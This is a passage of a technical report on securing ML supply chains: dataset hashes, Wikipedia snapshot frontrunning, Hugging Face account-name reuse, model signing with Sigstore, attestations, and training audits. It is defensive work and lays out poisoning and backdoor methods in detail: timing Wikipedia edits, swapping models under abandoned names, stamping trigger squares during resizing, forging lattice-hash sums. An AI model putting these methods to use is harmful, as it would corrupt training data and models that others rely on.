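| Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | SHA-256 hash, added after the warning |
| CommonPool, Re-LAION-5B | Hash of the image file |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hash |
| MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb, OBELISC | No hash when Carlini and colleagues checked |

Most of the large image tables therefore have usable hashes, but img2dataset, the usual download program, doesn't check them unless the user asks it to. Carlini and colleagues added the check to the program. As of October 2026, the *img2dataset* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, still lists it as off by default. The documentation recommends the check to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some mismatched images are still good. DataComp tells users to download CommonPool with a script that runs img2dataset,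 and its instructions don't mention checking hashes, so users should look at the script's settings before relying on it.

The documentation's example uses MD5. An MD5 check would detect an image swapped by somebody who buys an expired domain, but not one swapped by a website owner who had prepared two images with the same MD5 hash before the curators collected the data. SHA-256 would detect both.

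The hash also has to be computed before the image is altered. By default, img2dataset resizes every image to 256 by 256 pixels before saving it, so the saved file won't match the published hash even if the download was genuine. But the program also computes the SHA-256 hash of each image as it arrives and stores the result. Someone who downloaded a dataset without the check can therefore compare the stored hashes with the published ones and drop the mismatches before the next training run, without downloading anything again.

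*Theia* (2026) describes how its developers rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster pictures published as links because of copyright and bandwidth. Their program rejects incomplete files and error pages disguised as images, and replaces dead links with others until it has 100,000 intact pictures. These checks catch damaged files, but they would accept an intact picture substituted by a domain's new owner. Detecting that substitution would require a hash of the original picture, recorded when the dataset was collected.

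People still use and publish link datasets. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024 alone. That figure comes from Hugging Face, which hosts the tables, so it isn't comparable with the earlier study's 800 near-complete image downloads. LAION's *Open by default* lists a newer collection of 1.3 billion video addresses, and 80 million of the videos have been downloaded. Nobody can hash a video without downloading it, so there is no record of what the other 1.2 billion addresses originally led to.

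Making the check automatic would help more than publishing more hashes. In June 2026, contributors to curl, a widely used download program, were discussing whether it should verify hashes. One suggestion was to put the hash inside the web address, so that anyone who copies the link also copies the hash. A dataset table could use such links too, although re-encoded images would still be lost.

### Poisoning a snapshot just in time

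Text datasets often avoid the problem of changing links because somebody publishes a full copy. Wikipedia forbids programs from crawling its live pages and offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same bytes, which they can verify with a signed hash.

Wikipedia also lets anyone edit its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false statement inserted at a random time will rarely be in a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues described an attack they call *frontrunning*, in which an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach an article inserts the statement just before. The statement stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the article ten minutes later.

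The times turned out to be predictable. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and published live information about their progress. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order, at nearly the same speed every time. The attacker can therefore estimate:

time for this article ≈ start of the new snapshot + (time for this article in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

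If the last snapshot reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after it started, and the new one starts at 02:00, the attacker should expect the new one to reach that article at about 11:20. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, but not when it copied each article. The copy must have happened after the last edit that the snapshot includes and before the first one it leaves out. Because the programs copy articles in order, the edits to neighbouring articles narrow this down.

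Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get within about an hour of the right time on average. They then measured how quickly editors reversed edits, using all the edits from January 2021 to June 2022, and found that about 32% of the reversals took more than an hour.

An attacker's edit reaches the snapshot only if the program copies the article after the edit is made and before an editor undoes it. Since the exact time of the copy is unknown, the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the edit was made by the earliest possible time and survived until the latest. With the best choice of timing, 6.5% of attempts would succeed, averaged over all articles.

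The 6.5% figure is a cautious estimate for a single attempt at each article, and an attacker could repeat an edit after an editor removes it. Nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia at once, because Wikipedia would block accounts that made so many edits, so the danger is to a small number of chosen articles. Carlini and colleagues made no test edits, which would have harmed the encyclopedia, so the figure depends on how well past reversals predict the response to a deliberate attack.

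Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because there is less other text to train on.

A hash does not protect against frontrunning, because the false statement is already in the copy that the curators sign. The attacker alters the data at its source and needs only a few minutes of access.

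### Defences that depend on timing

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to how snapshots work. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when an article will be copied. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, a false edit is in place for about a tenth of the snapshot, so roughly 90% of the articles under attack would be copied clean. An attacker with many accounts could get more false edits into the snapshot by restoring each one after editors remove it.

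The second is for the curators to copy all the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make during that time. Going by past reversals, editors catch 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot as a five-minute delay. Only trusted editors' changes should count, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

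Curators can wait for corrections and still follow the rule of signing data as soon as it arrives if they sign twice. They can sign the raw copy at once, which protects it from storage attackers during the delay, and a day later sign the corrected version with a pointer to the first. Anyone can then see which passages the editors removed.

Both defences fail if nobody notices the edit. An attacker can choose articles that few people read or language editions with few editors, or make changes that look reasonable to a person but affect a model. Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, about the problem before they published, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it.

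The open web has no trusted editors. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies billions of pages that language model developers use for training, and nobody reviews the changes between one copy and the next. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image's caption only if it appears on many separate websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.

Attackers may not need to control a website, either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2025 and found public comments on 3.4% of them. A comment posted before the crawler arrives becomes part of the page, and a hash of the snapshot will cover it too.

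## Models downloaded from public hubs

Many teams download a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it, which costs far less than training one from scratch. Suppose the city does this for its traffic sounds, starting from street-sounds, a model that the research group StreetLab has published on Hugging Face. The city now collects the model when it downloads it.

StreetLab can sign the model after training, so that anyone can check that the files are the ones StreetLab released. The city can also sign a record of the exact files it downloaded, so that it can check later that it is still using the same ones.

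### How a name can lead to a different model

Someone who breaks into the hub can replace a model's files directly, and someone who steals a publisher's credentials can upload new ones. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 exposed Hugging Face access tokens, and some account holders can change hundreds of models.

The same request can also return different files without any break-in. Download code usually requests a model by account and name, such as "StreetLab/street-sounds", and gets the latest version. It can request a named version, such as "v1.0", but the publisher can later point that name to different files.

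Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register a Hugging Face account name after its owner had deleted the account. If StreetLab deletes its account, the city's download code stops working, which at least gives a warning. If a stranger then registers the name and uploads another model called street-sounds, the code works again but downloads the stranger's model.

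If StreetLab transfers its models to a new account, for example after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the city's code keeps working. If StreetLab then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect. The city then receives a different model, with no failed download to warn it.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. Both catalogues offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected to their own server. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI, the environment was a container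 with limited access, but on Azure they gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint. They removed the hidden code after the tests.

Vertex AI had put a green tick next to such models. The tick showed that Google had verified that the model could run on the service, but not who had published it. After hearing from the researchers in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. However, a scan that looks only for missing accounts would not detect a name that somebody re-registers before the next scan. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim, sometimes in default settings that users might never look at.

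### Recording the first download

Saraf and Balassiano recommend *pinning*, or requesting one exact version. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a program that tracks changes to files. Git gives every saved version, or *commit*, an ID computed by hashing its contents and history. A stranger who takes over StreetLab's name can't feasibly produce a different model with the same full ID. If the city requests that ID, it gets either the original version or an error.

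Pinning still relies on the hub to return the right files, unless the download program recomputes the hashes. The city can remove this dependence by making a record as soon as the download finishes:

r = (hub, account and model name, full commit ID, list of paths and hashes, signer, claimed time)

The city signs the record, enters it in a transparency log and checks the files against it before each use. It should also keep a copy of the model, in case StreetLab deletes the original.

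This record can't show whether the first copy was good. If a stranger took over StreetLab's name in May and the city first downloaded the model in June, the city has recorded the stranger's model, and every later check will pass. Security engineers call trusting the first copy in this way *trust on first use*. The city could compare its hashes with those of a team that downloaded the same version earlier, but the hashes will also match if both teams downloaded it after the swap.

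### What the publisher signs

A signature from StreetLab can expose a swap made before anyone at the city had heard of the model. Without one, users have little evidence that the model is genuine. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that public hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches the one its developers meant to produce.

Their library, released in April 2025, signs models of any size and in any file format. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced a formal standard for its signatures. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. An OMS signature takes four steps to build:

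1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each path with its hash.
2. It puts the list into a *statement* in the in-toto format, a general format for claims about software. The statement also names its type, currently version 1.0 of the model signature.
3. It signs the statement and puts both into an envelope in the DSSE format described earlier.
4. It adds whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate and proof of a log entry, and saves everything as a *bundle*. This is a single file, usually called model.sig, that sits next to the model.

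The single list matters because a model's files have to fit together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that signing each file separately would let users combine files that don't belong together. Suppose the settings file numbers the classes car, truck, tram in the first version of street-sounds and truck, car, tram in the second. If an attacker combined the old settings with the new weights, the model would label every truck it recognised as a car, although StreetLab had signed both files. With OMS, the mixture wouldn't match either version's list.

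To verify the model, the city gives the program the folder, the bundle and the signer's expected identity. The program checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files again, and compares the new hashes with the signed list. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing one of IBM's Granite models and then deleting its settings file, which made verification fail.

The signature protects the model only from the moment StreetLab signs it. Google, which helped develop the library, assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, notes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that an insider could change a model between the end of training and its publication. It therefore recommends signing as early as possible and suggests a second signature at publication.

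Anyone who converts or compresses the model also has to sign it again. If the city downloads a compressed copy that a volunteer made, StreetLab's signature won't match, and the city has to decide whether it trusts the volunteer.

### Signing with an identity instead of a key

OMS works with ordinary keys and certificates, but Google and the library's other developers recommend Sigstore, which spares publishers from looking after a key for years. Instead of a key, users trust an identity, such as an email address or an automated workflow on the software site GitHub. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how it works:

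1. StreetLab's release manager logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token confirming the email address.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair. It signs the email address with the private key to prove that it holds the key.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and that signature. It then issues a certificate linking the public key to the email address, typically valid for ten minutes.
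4. The program signs the model's statement.
5. It submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and receives an inclusion proof for the bundle.
6. The program no longer needs the private key and can discard it.

A user can check the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The certificate expires after ten minutes, and anyone who steals the private key after that cannot use it to make a signature that passes the check.

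A thief who takes over the release manager's email account, or a dishonest employee with the right login, can still obtain a new certificate and sign anything. Sigstore doesn't prevent this, but it leaves an entry in a public log under StreetLab's identity. Sigstore's page for the library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), therefore advises signers to watch the log for unexpected entries. Users get no warning from the log if StreetLab never checks it.

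A signing identity, like an account name, can also pass to a new owner. If StreetLab closes and lets its domain expire, whoever buys the domain can recreate the release manager's email address and may be able to get certificates for it. Signatures made with those certificates would look genuine to a user who expects that address. If a publisher has been silent for a long time, the city should find out who controls the address before accepting a new version.

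The table shows what each protection exposes if the city uses it correctly and expects the right signer.

| What happens | Publisher's signature | City's own record |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder at the hub swaps files before the city's first download | Exposes it | Doesn't expose it |
| The intruder swaps them after the first download | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| A thief uploads a bad model with StreetLab's hub login | Exposes it, unless the thief can also sign as StreetLab | Exposes it, if the city has an earlier copy on record |
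| A stranger registers StreetLab's abandoned account name | Exposes it, unless the stranger also gets its signing identity | Exposes it, if the city has an earlier copy on record |
| A version name moves to another signed release | Doesn't expose it | Exposes it |
| The hub offers an old signed release as the latest | Doesn't expose it | Exposes it only if the city has recorded a newer one |

### Checks that accept too much

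A bundle includes the certificate needed to check its signature, but accepting any certificate that comes with it is as unsafe as copying a public key from a hacked page. CoSAI recommends deciding which signers to trust before checking the files. With Sigstore, the user must also specify the identity provider, because two providers might vouch for different people under the same name.

IBM's instructions for its Granite models show how easily this check can be missed. For models up to version 4.2, the command in IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* specifies an IBM email address and IBM's own identity provider. From version 5.0 on, the command specifies only the root certificate of DigiCert, a company that issues certificates to many organisations. The program prints the fingerprints (hashes) of the certificates it used, and users have to compare them with three that IBM lists to notice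 a wrong signer. A script that checks only whether the command succeeded might accept a model signed by another DigiCert customer, so it needs to compare the fingerprints too.

Unlisted files are as much of a risk in a model's folder as in a dataset's. By default the library rejects a folder with extra files, but since version 1.1.0 users can tell it to ignore them, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. This option is convenient if the folder also contains the team's notes, but it lets an attacker add a second copy of the weights in pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when a program opens the file. Hubs often offer a model in several formats, so the extra copy wouldn't look out of place, and some programs might load it instead of the signed one.

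Signers can leave out files as well. The library skips Git's own files by default, and newer signatures record which paths the signer left out so that the verifier can skip them too. Anything in those places is unprotected. Users can avoid both problems by copying only the listed files into an empty folder, then verifying and loading the model there.

The hardest error to notice is accepting a valid signature on an outdated version. Suppose StreetLab discovers a backdoor in version 1 of street-sounds and releases a clean version 2. An attacker who controls the hub can keep offering version 1, with its original bundle, labeled as version 2. The files match the list, the signer is StreetLab and the log entry is genuine. Letting certificates expire after ten minutes doesn't help, because signatures already made with them remain valid.

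The basic OMS statement is a list of files and hashes, so it doesn't show which version is current. When Maruseac and colleagues announced the standard, adding the version number was still only planned. Even a signed version number would only help a user who knew that version 2 existed. The log could show that StreetLab had signed something more recently, but not that users should stop using version 1.

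StreetLab could solve this by publishing a short signed notice that lists the current version and any withdrawn ones. The notice would need to expire after perhaps a week, so that an attacker couldn't keep showing users an old one. Pinning makes these notices more necessary, because a team that pins version 1 avoids bad updates but also never receives the correction. Someone at the city has to check for withdrawals and decide when to move to a new version.

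### Errors in the checking software

Version 1.0 of the library had a serious fault in its command-line program. When verification failed, the program also reported that verification had passed, and it returned a success exit code. An automated system that relied on the exit code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault, but the *model-signing* page on the package index DepScope lists no known vulnerabilities for the library, so a team that only scans for published vulnerabilities might not learn that it needs to update.

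As of May 2026, the library's latest version was 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025. Its developers called version 1.0 stable, but the package page still lists the library as alpha software, and IBM describes its own model signing as experimental.

The library relies on another package, sigstore-python, which has had two published vulnerabilities of low severity:

- Before version 3.6.0, the package could trust the time of a log entry without signed evidence for it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, explains that other checks would still stop an attacker from passing off a forged signature. Version 1.1.1 of the library requires a later version of the package, so it isn't affected.
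- Before version 4.2.0, an attacker on the network could trick a publisher into signing with the attacker's identity during login. The maintainers call this "confusing but not dangerous" in GitHub's *GHSA-hm8f-75xx-w2vr* (2026), and users who expect the publisher's identity would reject the signature. The library accepts sigstore-python from version 4.0 on, so some installations may still have this fault.

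Other Sigstore programs have had worse problems. The Ruby version compared the file with its signed hash but ignored the result. OSV's *GHSA-mhg6-2q2v-9h2c* explains that an attacker could therefore present a valid statement about one file as if it were about another. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for software packages, could accept a bundle with an unrelated log entry. According to GitLab, someone with a stolen key could use this to hide a signature from the key's owner, and the fault had returned after an earlier fix.

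These faults arose because the programs ignored a failed check or left out a comparison, not because the cryptography was broken. A test with a genuine model would still have passed, so a team should also test its verifier on models that ought to fail. The team can change one byte, add a file, use a bundle from another model and sign a copy with the wrong identity. If the training system accepts any of these, its successful checks can't be relied on.

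### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, though Sigstore gives the date as July 2025. IBM began signing models in autumn 2025, starting with Granite 4.0. Soule and Bergmann say in *IBM Granite 4.0* that every version of those models on Hugging Face comes with a model.sig file. In June 2026, Red Hat released a supported version of the signing tool for its customers (*RHSA-2026:24483*, 2026).

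Signatures are rare across the public hubs. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, an older tool that requires them to manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the hub's models used this option. That figure predates OMS, and there seems to be no published count of OMS signatures on the hub.

Even less is known about how many users verify what they download. DepScope recorded 1,584 downloads of the library in one week in April 2026. This is a poor measure of verification because it includes downloads by publishers who only sign models and by automated systems that reinstall the library for every job, while a single installation can check thousands of models. But the number is small for a tool meant to protect everyone who downloads a model.

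Signing was optional and awkward on Python's public package index. Few developers uploaded GPG-style signatures, and users couldn't verify many of them, so the index dropped support for them in 2023. It adopted signed statements based on Sigstore in November 2024.

The Sigstore paper *Taming the Wild West of ML*, by Meiklejohn and colleagues, proposes that model hubs sign models by default. Publishers already log in to the hub, so it could act as their identity provider and sign each upload without any extra work for them. The hub could also verify the signatures and mark the models that pass. Users could then rely on the hub's mark or verify the signatures themselves.

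This would probably increase adoption more than asking every publisher to install a tool, but it would tie the signature to the hub account. A thief with StreetLab's hub login could sign as StreetLab. So could a stranger who registered StreetLab's abandoned name, unless the hub never reissued names or put a permanent account number in each certificate. Users who relied on the hub's mark would also have no protection from an intruder who controlled the hub. For important models, a team would still have to run the check on its own machines and compare the signer with an identity it had learned outside the hub.

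## From signed data to a trained model

A signature covers exact bytes, but a training program rarely uses the bytes that the collector signed. Most programs first shrink pictures, drop poor samples or cut text into *tokens*, the numbered pieces of words that language models work with. Each step produces new bytes with a new hash, so the original signature doesn't match the result, even if nobody has tampered with the data. Unless something links the new files to the signed ones, an attacker can alter the new files while the originals still match their signature.

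### One photo on its way to the network

Suppose the city also installs cameras, and photo 77 shows a truck. Its collection record ties the hash of the JPEG file to the label "truck", and the dataset's Merkle root covers the record. Four things happen to the photo before the network sees it:

| Step | What the program does | Does the signed hash still match? | What can link the result to the original |
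|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes blurred photos and keeps this one | Yes, but the dataset has a new root | A signed list of the removed photos |
| Resizing | Decodes the JPEG and shrinks it to 224 × 224 pixels | No | A rerun or a signed statement |
| Random changes | Crops and mirrors the photo differently on each pass | No | The signed starting number (seed) of the random generator |
| Batching | Groups the photo with 63 others | No | A signed list of the 64 identifiers, in order |

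The most direct way to check the resized photo is to make it again. An auditor checks the original against the collection record, resizes it with the same program and settings, and compares the two results. This way, the auditor doesn't have to trust the machine that did the first resizing.

This works only if the step is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Random cropping is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so the city doesn't need to sign a new version of every photo for every pass. But two versions of an image library may round pixel values differently, so the auditor also needs the exact library version. A filter that uses a neural network to judge sharpness is harder to repeat, because a photo near the cut-off may pass on one graphics processor (GPU) and fail on another.

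Rerunning a step takes as much computation as running it the first time, so an auditor may check only a sample. If an attacker altered 48 of 9,600 photos, a random sample of 96 would include at least one of them 38% of the time, and a sample of 960 would 99% of the time. The auditor has to choose the sample after the city has committed to the resized photos, or the attacker could avoid altering the ones that will be checked.

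Many pipelines can't be rerun. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) tried to repeat 40 machine learning pipeline steps offline, taken from public projects that use DVC, a program that tracks such steps. Thirty-two attempts failed, often because a file or software package was missing, and four steps gave different outputs when run twice on the same inputs. Many public DVC projects are coursework or hobbies, so a company's pipeline may do better, but a city that wants to rely on reruns should test them before it needs them.

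### Attestations

The alternative is for each step to sign an attestation, a statement of what it did:

A = (step, hash of the program, settings, input hashes, output hashes, signer, time)

The attestation for resizing photo 77 should give the hash of the whole collection record as the input and the hash of a new record as the output. The new record should contain the identifier, the resized photo's hash and the label. If the attestation named only the two picture files, somebody could change the label during resizing and the attestation would still be correct.

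An auditor can then work backwards from the training batch. They find the attestation that lists the resized photo as an output, verify its signature, and confirm that the signer was allowed to resize photos and used an approved program. They then use the input hash to find the collection record, and from there the dataset's signed root. One attestation can cover the whole dataset if it records the root before and after the step.

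With attestations, an auditor doesn't have to rerun each step, but must trust whoever runs and signs it. Suppose an attacker controls the server that resizes the photos. The server reads the genuine photo 77, adds a white square to one corner as a backdoor trigger, and signs an attestation that names the genuine photo as input and the altered one as output. Every hash and signature will verify, but the attestation falsely claims that resizing turned the first picture into the second. An auditor can discover this only by repeating the step.

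The same weakness affects longer chains. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposed an internet standard with a chain of signed records that runs from the Merkle root of the training data to the model's weights, and then to each of the model's answers. The record for the weights contains the hash of the record for the data. But the signer enters that hash, so nothing in the chain shows that the training program read the data. The sample record also has a field for the number of suspected poisoned documents, set to zero, and a dishonest signer could enter zero without checking the data. The proposal expired in October 2026.

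Restricting what the signing machine can run makes false statements harder to produce. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training service that itself observes each job and signs the record. It accepts only pre-approved types of job, because a user who could run arbitrary code on it could falsify the record. So far it supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, a standard training library. The city's truck detector might fit, but a research team that writes its own training code could not use the service.

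### Atlas: attestations from protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that isolates a program's memory even from the machine's operating system. It can also sign a measurement, a hash of the loaded program, so that someone elsewhere can tell which program is running. This lets people run their own code with less risk of false statements about what they ran.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a system on this idea at Intel Labs. They had in mind companies that rent training from an outside provider they don't fully trust. For each step in the pipeline, Atlas does the following:

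1. A helper program hashes the inputs and asks a verification service whether they match known good values and have a valid history.
2. The step runs in protected memory.
3. The helper hashes the outputs and adds the measurements of the hardware and software.
4. It includes the hash of each input's own attestation, so that the records form a chain.
5. It signs everything with a key generated inside the protected hardware and enters the record in a transparency log.

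If the city's resizing program ran this way, an intruder with the provider's administrator password would find it much harder to alter the program in memory or sign in its name. But the measurement doesn't show that the program works as it should. A resizing program that stamps white squares would also get a genuine attestation, so somebody has to review the program and tell the verifiers which measurement to expect.

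Atlas assumes that the hardware, the log operators, the verifiers and the model's users are trustworthy. It doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through things like timing or power use. The omission matters because a dishonest provider owns the machines and can open them.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on the fine-tuning (further training) of BERT, an older language model. Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, mainly because writing the signed records took time. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary. They argue that the design resists attacks but didn't try any on it. Their prototype also put the verifier in the same helper program as the code that makes the attestations, although the design depends on verifiers independent of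 the provider.

A larger gap is that Atlas does not yet protect computation on the GPU, where most of the training computation happens, although it does protect transfers between the main processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs have their own protected mode, which could close this gap.

### A gate in front of the training system

Attestations are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, dataset or software package must pass before it enters a training or deployment system. The producer signs claims about the data, code, settings and software behind a model, along with the results of security scans. The claims contain the model's hash, so nobody can attach them to another model.

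The gate checks the signatures, scans the files for hidden code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks them. Suppose the city downloads a model with no known signer, in a format that can run code when a program opens it. The gate would quarantine the model and list what is missing. The publisher could then sign it or repackage it in a safer format. If the model tried to contact an outside server when tested in an isolated environment, the gate would block it.

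| | Spoczynski and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the signature binds together | The inputs and outputs of each step, the hardware and software it ran on, and the earlier attestations | A model's hash and the producer's claims about its training and release |
| What users have to trust | The protected hardware, the log and the verifiers | The gate, its records and whoever signed the claims |
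| If evidence is missing | The chain of records has a gap that a verifier can detect | The gate quarantines the file |
| Measurements | Training less than 8% slower, in preliminary tests | None yet |

The two designs would work well together because Atlas produces the kind of evidence the gate needs. On its own, the gate can't detect a false claim that has a valid signature. Tan and colleagues plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A rule can fire without stopping the attack, so they should also report how many malicious files got through.

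Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested a gate that uses signed test results to decide whether a new version of an AI system can be released. They tried nine manipulations, such as presenting a fairness test of an older dataset, or letting the team that built a model sign its own robustness test. A gate that checked only for valid signatures stopped three of them. A stricter gate, which also checked who had signed, how old each result was, and which data and rules it applied to, stopped eight.

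The ninth got past every gate because nobody had listed one of a fairness test's inputs, a file defining groups of people. When the file changed, the old test result still looked current. No signer was dishonest, and every hash in the record was correct.

In the public DVC pipelines, 54% of the steps that ran Python code failed to declare at least one code file they used. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 38,083 changes to 714 pipelines and found that in 3.3% of them, DVC would have reused an old result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. Of the 40 cases they reviewed by hand, 36 had a real missing input, and in 14 the change had plausibly affected the result.

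One example comes from Cook County, Illinois, whose assessor publishes the code it uses to value homes for tax. In January 2024 somebody changed one line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. The script wasn't on the list of inputs, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The county fixed the list that August. Software can find most such omissions. Adding every imported code file to the lists cut the share of affected changes from 3.3% to 0.4%. The city's resizing step should likewise record which files it opens instead of relying on a list written by hand.

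### From the check to the GPU

Even with a perfect chain of attestations, an attacker with access to the disk can swap a photo after it is checked but before it is used for training. The remedy is to read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and train on the same bytes.

Hashing the data takes time on every pass through it. *Sentry*, a 2025 paper, reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Some newer systems also copy data straight from storage to the GPU, so the CPU never handles the bytes that the network will use. Sentry therefore computes the hashes on the GPU, after the data has arrived.

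For a model, Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. Training programs shuffle a dataset's samples, which would change a Merkle root, so for datasets Sentry uses a *lattice hash*, which adds up the hashes of the samples. For example, if three photos have the two-digit hashes 37, 81 and 24, and the sum keeps only its last two digits, the total is 42 in any order. In the real version, each hash is a list of 32 numbers from 0 to 65,535, and Sentry adds each position separately and drops the overflow.

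Sums also make mixing datasets easy. If a batch contains photos from the city and from a neighbouring town, Sentry keeps a running total for each dataset. At the end of the pass, it compares both totals with the values their owners signed.

The GPU authenticated models up to 269 times as fast as the processor, and datasets up to 180 times as fast. The 269-fold speedup was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions, the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast. The processor also had to hash the model as a single stream of bytes, which leaves most of its 64 cores idle, so a parallel method would narrow the gap.

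Data loading as a whole, including decoding and resizing, was up to 27 times faster for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and up to 10 times faster for a set of texts. The share of loading time spent on authentication matters more to a user deciding whether to check the data on every pass. With small batches, that share was 13% for pictures and 5% for texts on the GPU, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU.

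As it stands, Sentry would not catch the attack on the traffic labels. Its hash of a picture covers the pixel values but not the label, so an attacker could change 48 labels without affecting the total. The city would have to add the label to the bytes that Sentry hashes. It would also need to sign a hash of the decoded pixels at collection, because Sentry doesn't receive the JPEG file whose hash is in the collection record.

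The total is also complete only after the last batch, when the network has already trained on every altered photo. If the check fails, the engineer has to discard that network. Hashing the data in a separate pass before training would avoid this, but the data could again be altered between the check and its use unless it stayed in GPU memory.

A sum is also easier to forge than a Merkle root. Adding 65,536 copies of the same photo leaves the total unchanged, because each number in the copies' sum wraps around to zero, so the owner has to sign the number of samples as well. In a more serious attack, which keeps the number of samples the same, the attacker poisons some photos and then prepares about four billion versions of each of 32,768 others, with changes too small to see. A method that David Wagner published in 2002 can select one version of each so that the total equals the signed value.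 This takes roughly 2⁴⁷ steps, which is feasible for a well-equipped attacker, and CIFAR-10's training set, with 50,000 pictures, is large enough for it. Using 1,024 numbers per hash instead of 32 would make the attack infeasible, but each total would take up two kilobytes.

Sentry assumes that the people who sign and verify the data have secure machines. The attacker may tamper with files anywhere until they reach GPU memory, but not with the program that checks them. Sentry therefore protects an honest engineer from an attacker who tampers with stored files. A dishonest engineer could still switch off the check or load a second folder of unsigned photos.

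### Did the training use anything else?

Suppose the city hires a company to train its network. The company receives the signed photos and returns a model. The city wants to know whether the company trained on those photos and nothing else.

Models tend to memorise parts of their training data, so testing the finished model for traces of the city's photos can suggest that the company used them. The test can't rule out that the company also used other photos.

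A mathematical proof could settle all of this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a company commits to its dataset and its weights, then proves, without revealing either, that training on the dataset produced the weights. The company can later prove that its answers to an auditor's questions about them are correct. But such proofs are slow. One recent system needs almost a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights, and today's language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. *OVIG* (2026) also says that current proof systems need too much computation for routine training of large models.

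An auditor can save computation by repeating only a random part of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021), the company saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the batches it used. The auditor loads some of the saved weights, repeats the training up to the next save, and compares the results. Other researchers later found ways to build false records that pass this check with less work than honest training.

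In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) measured how well random replay works on small networks with up to 500,000 weights. In one attack, the trainer skipped part of the run and submitted old weights for the missing stretch. The auditor replayed ten segments of 50 steps each. When the trainer had skipped half the run, the auditor caught every case. With 10% skipped, between 31% and 49% of the false runs passed, roughly in line with the 35% expected from probability theory.

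The auditor would catch a single altered segment, which might be enough to plant a backdoor, only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Some GPU calculations also don't repeat exactly, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. For one type of network, the tolerance was so wide that a segment missing 15 of its 50 steps passed.

Auditors can also choose which steps to replay. Proof-of-Learning prioritizes steps with unusually large weight changes, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) groups steps by measurements taken during training and samples from each group. These methods help against careless attackers, but an attacker who knows the selection rule can try to make false steps look ordinary.

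### Training Witnesses

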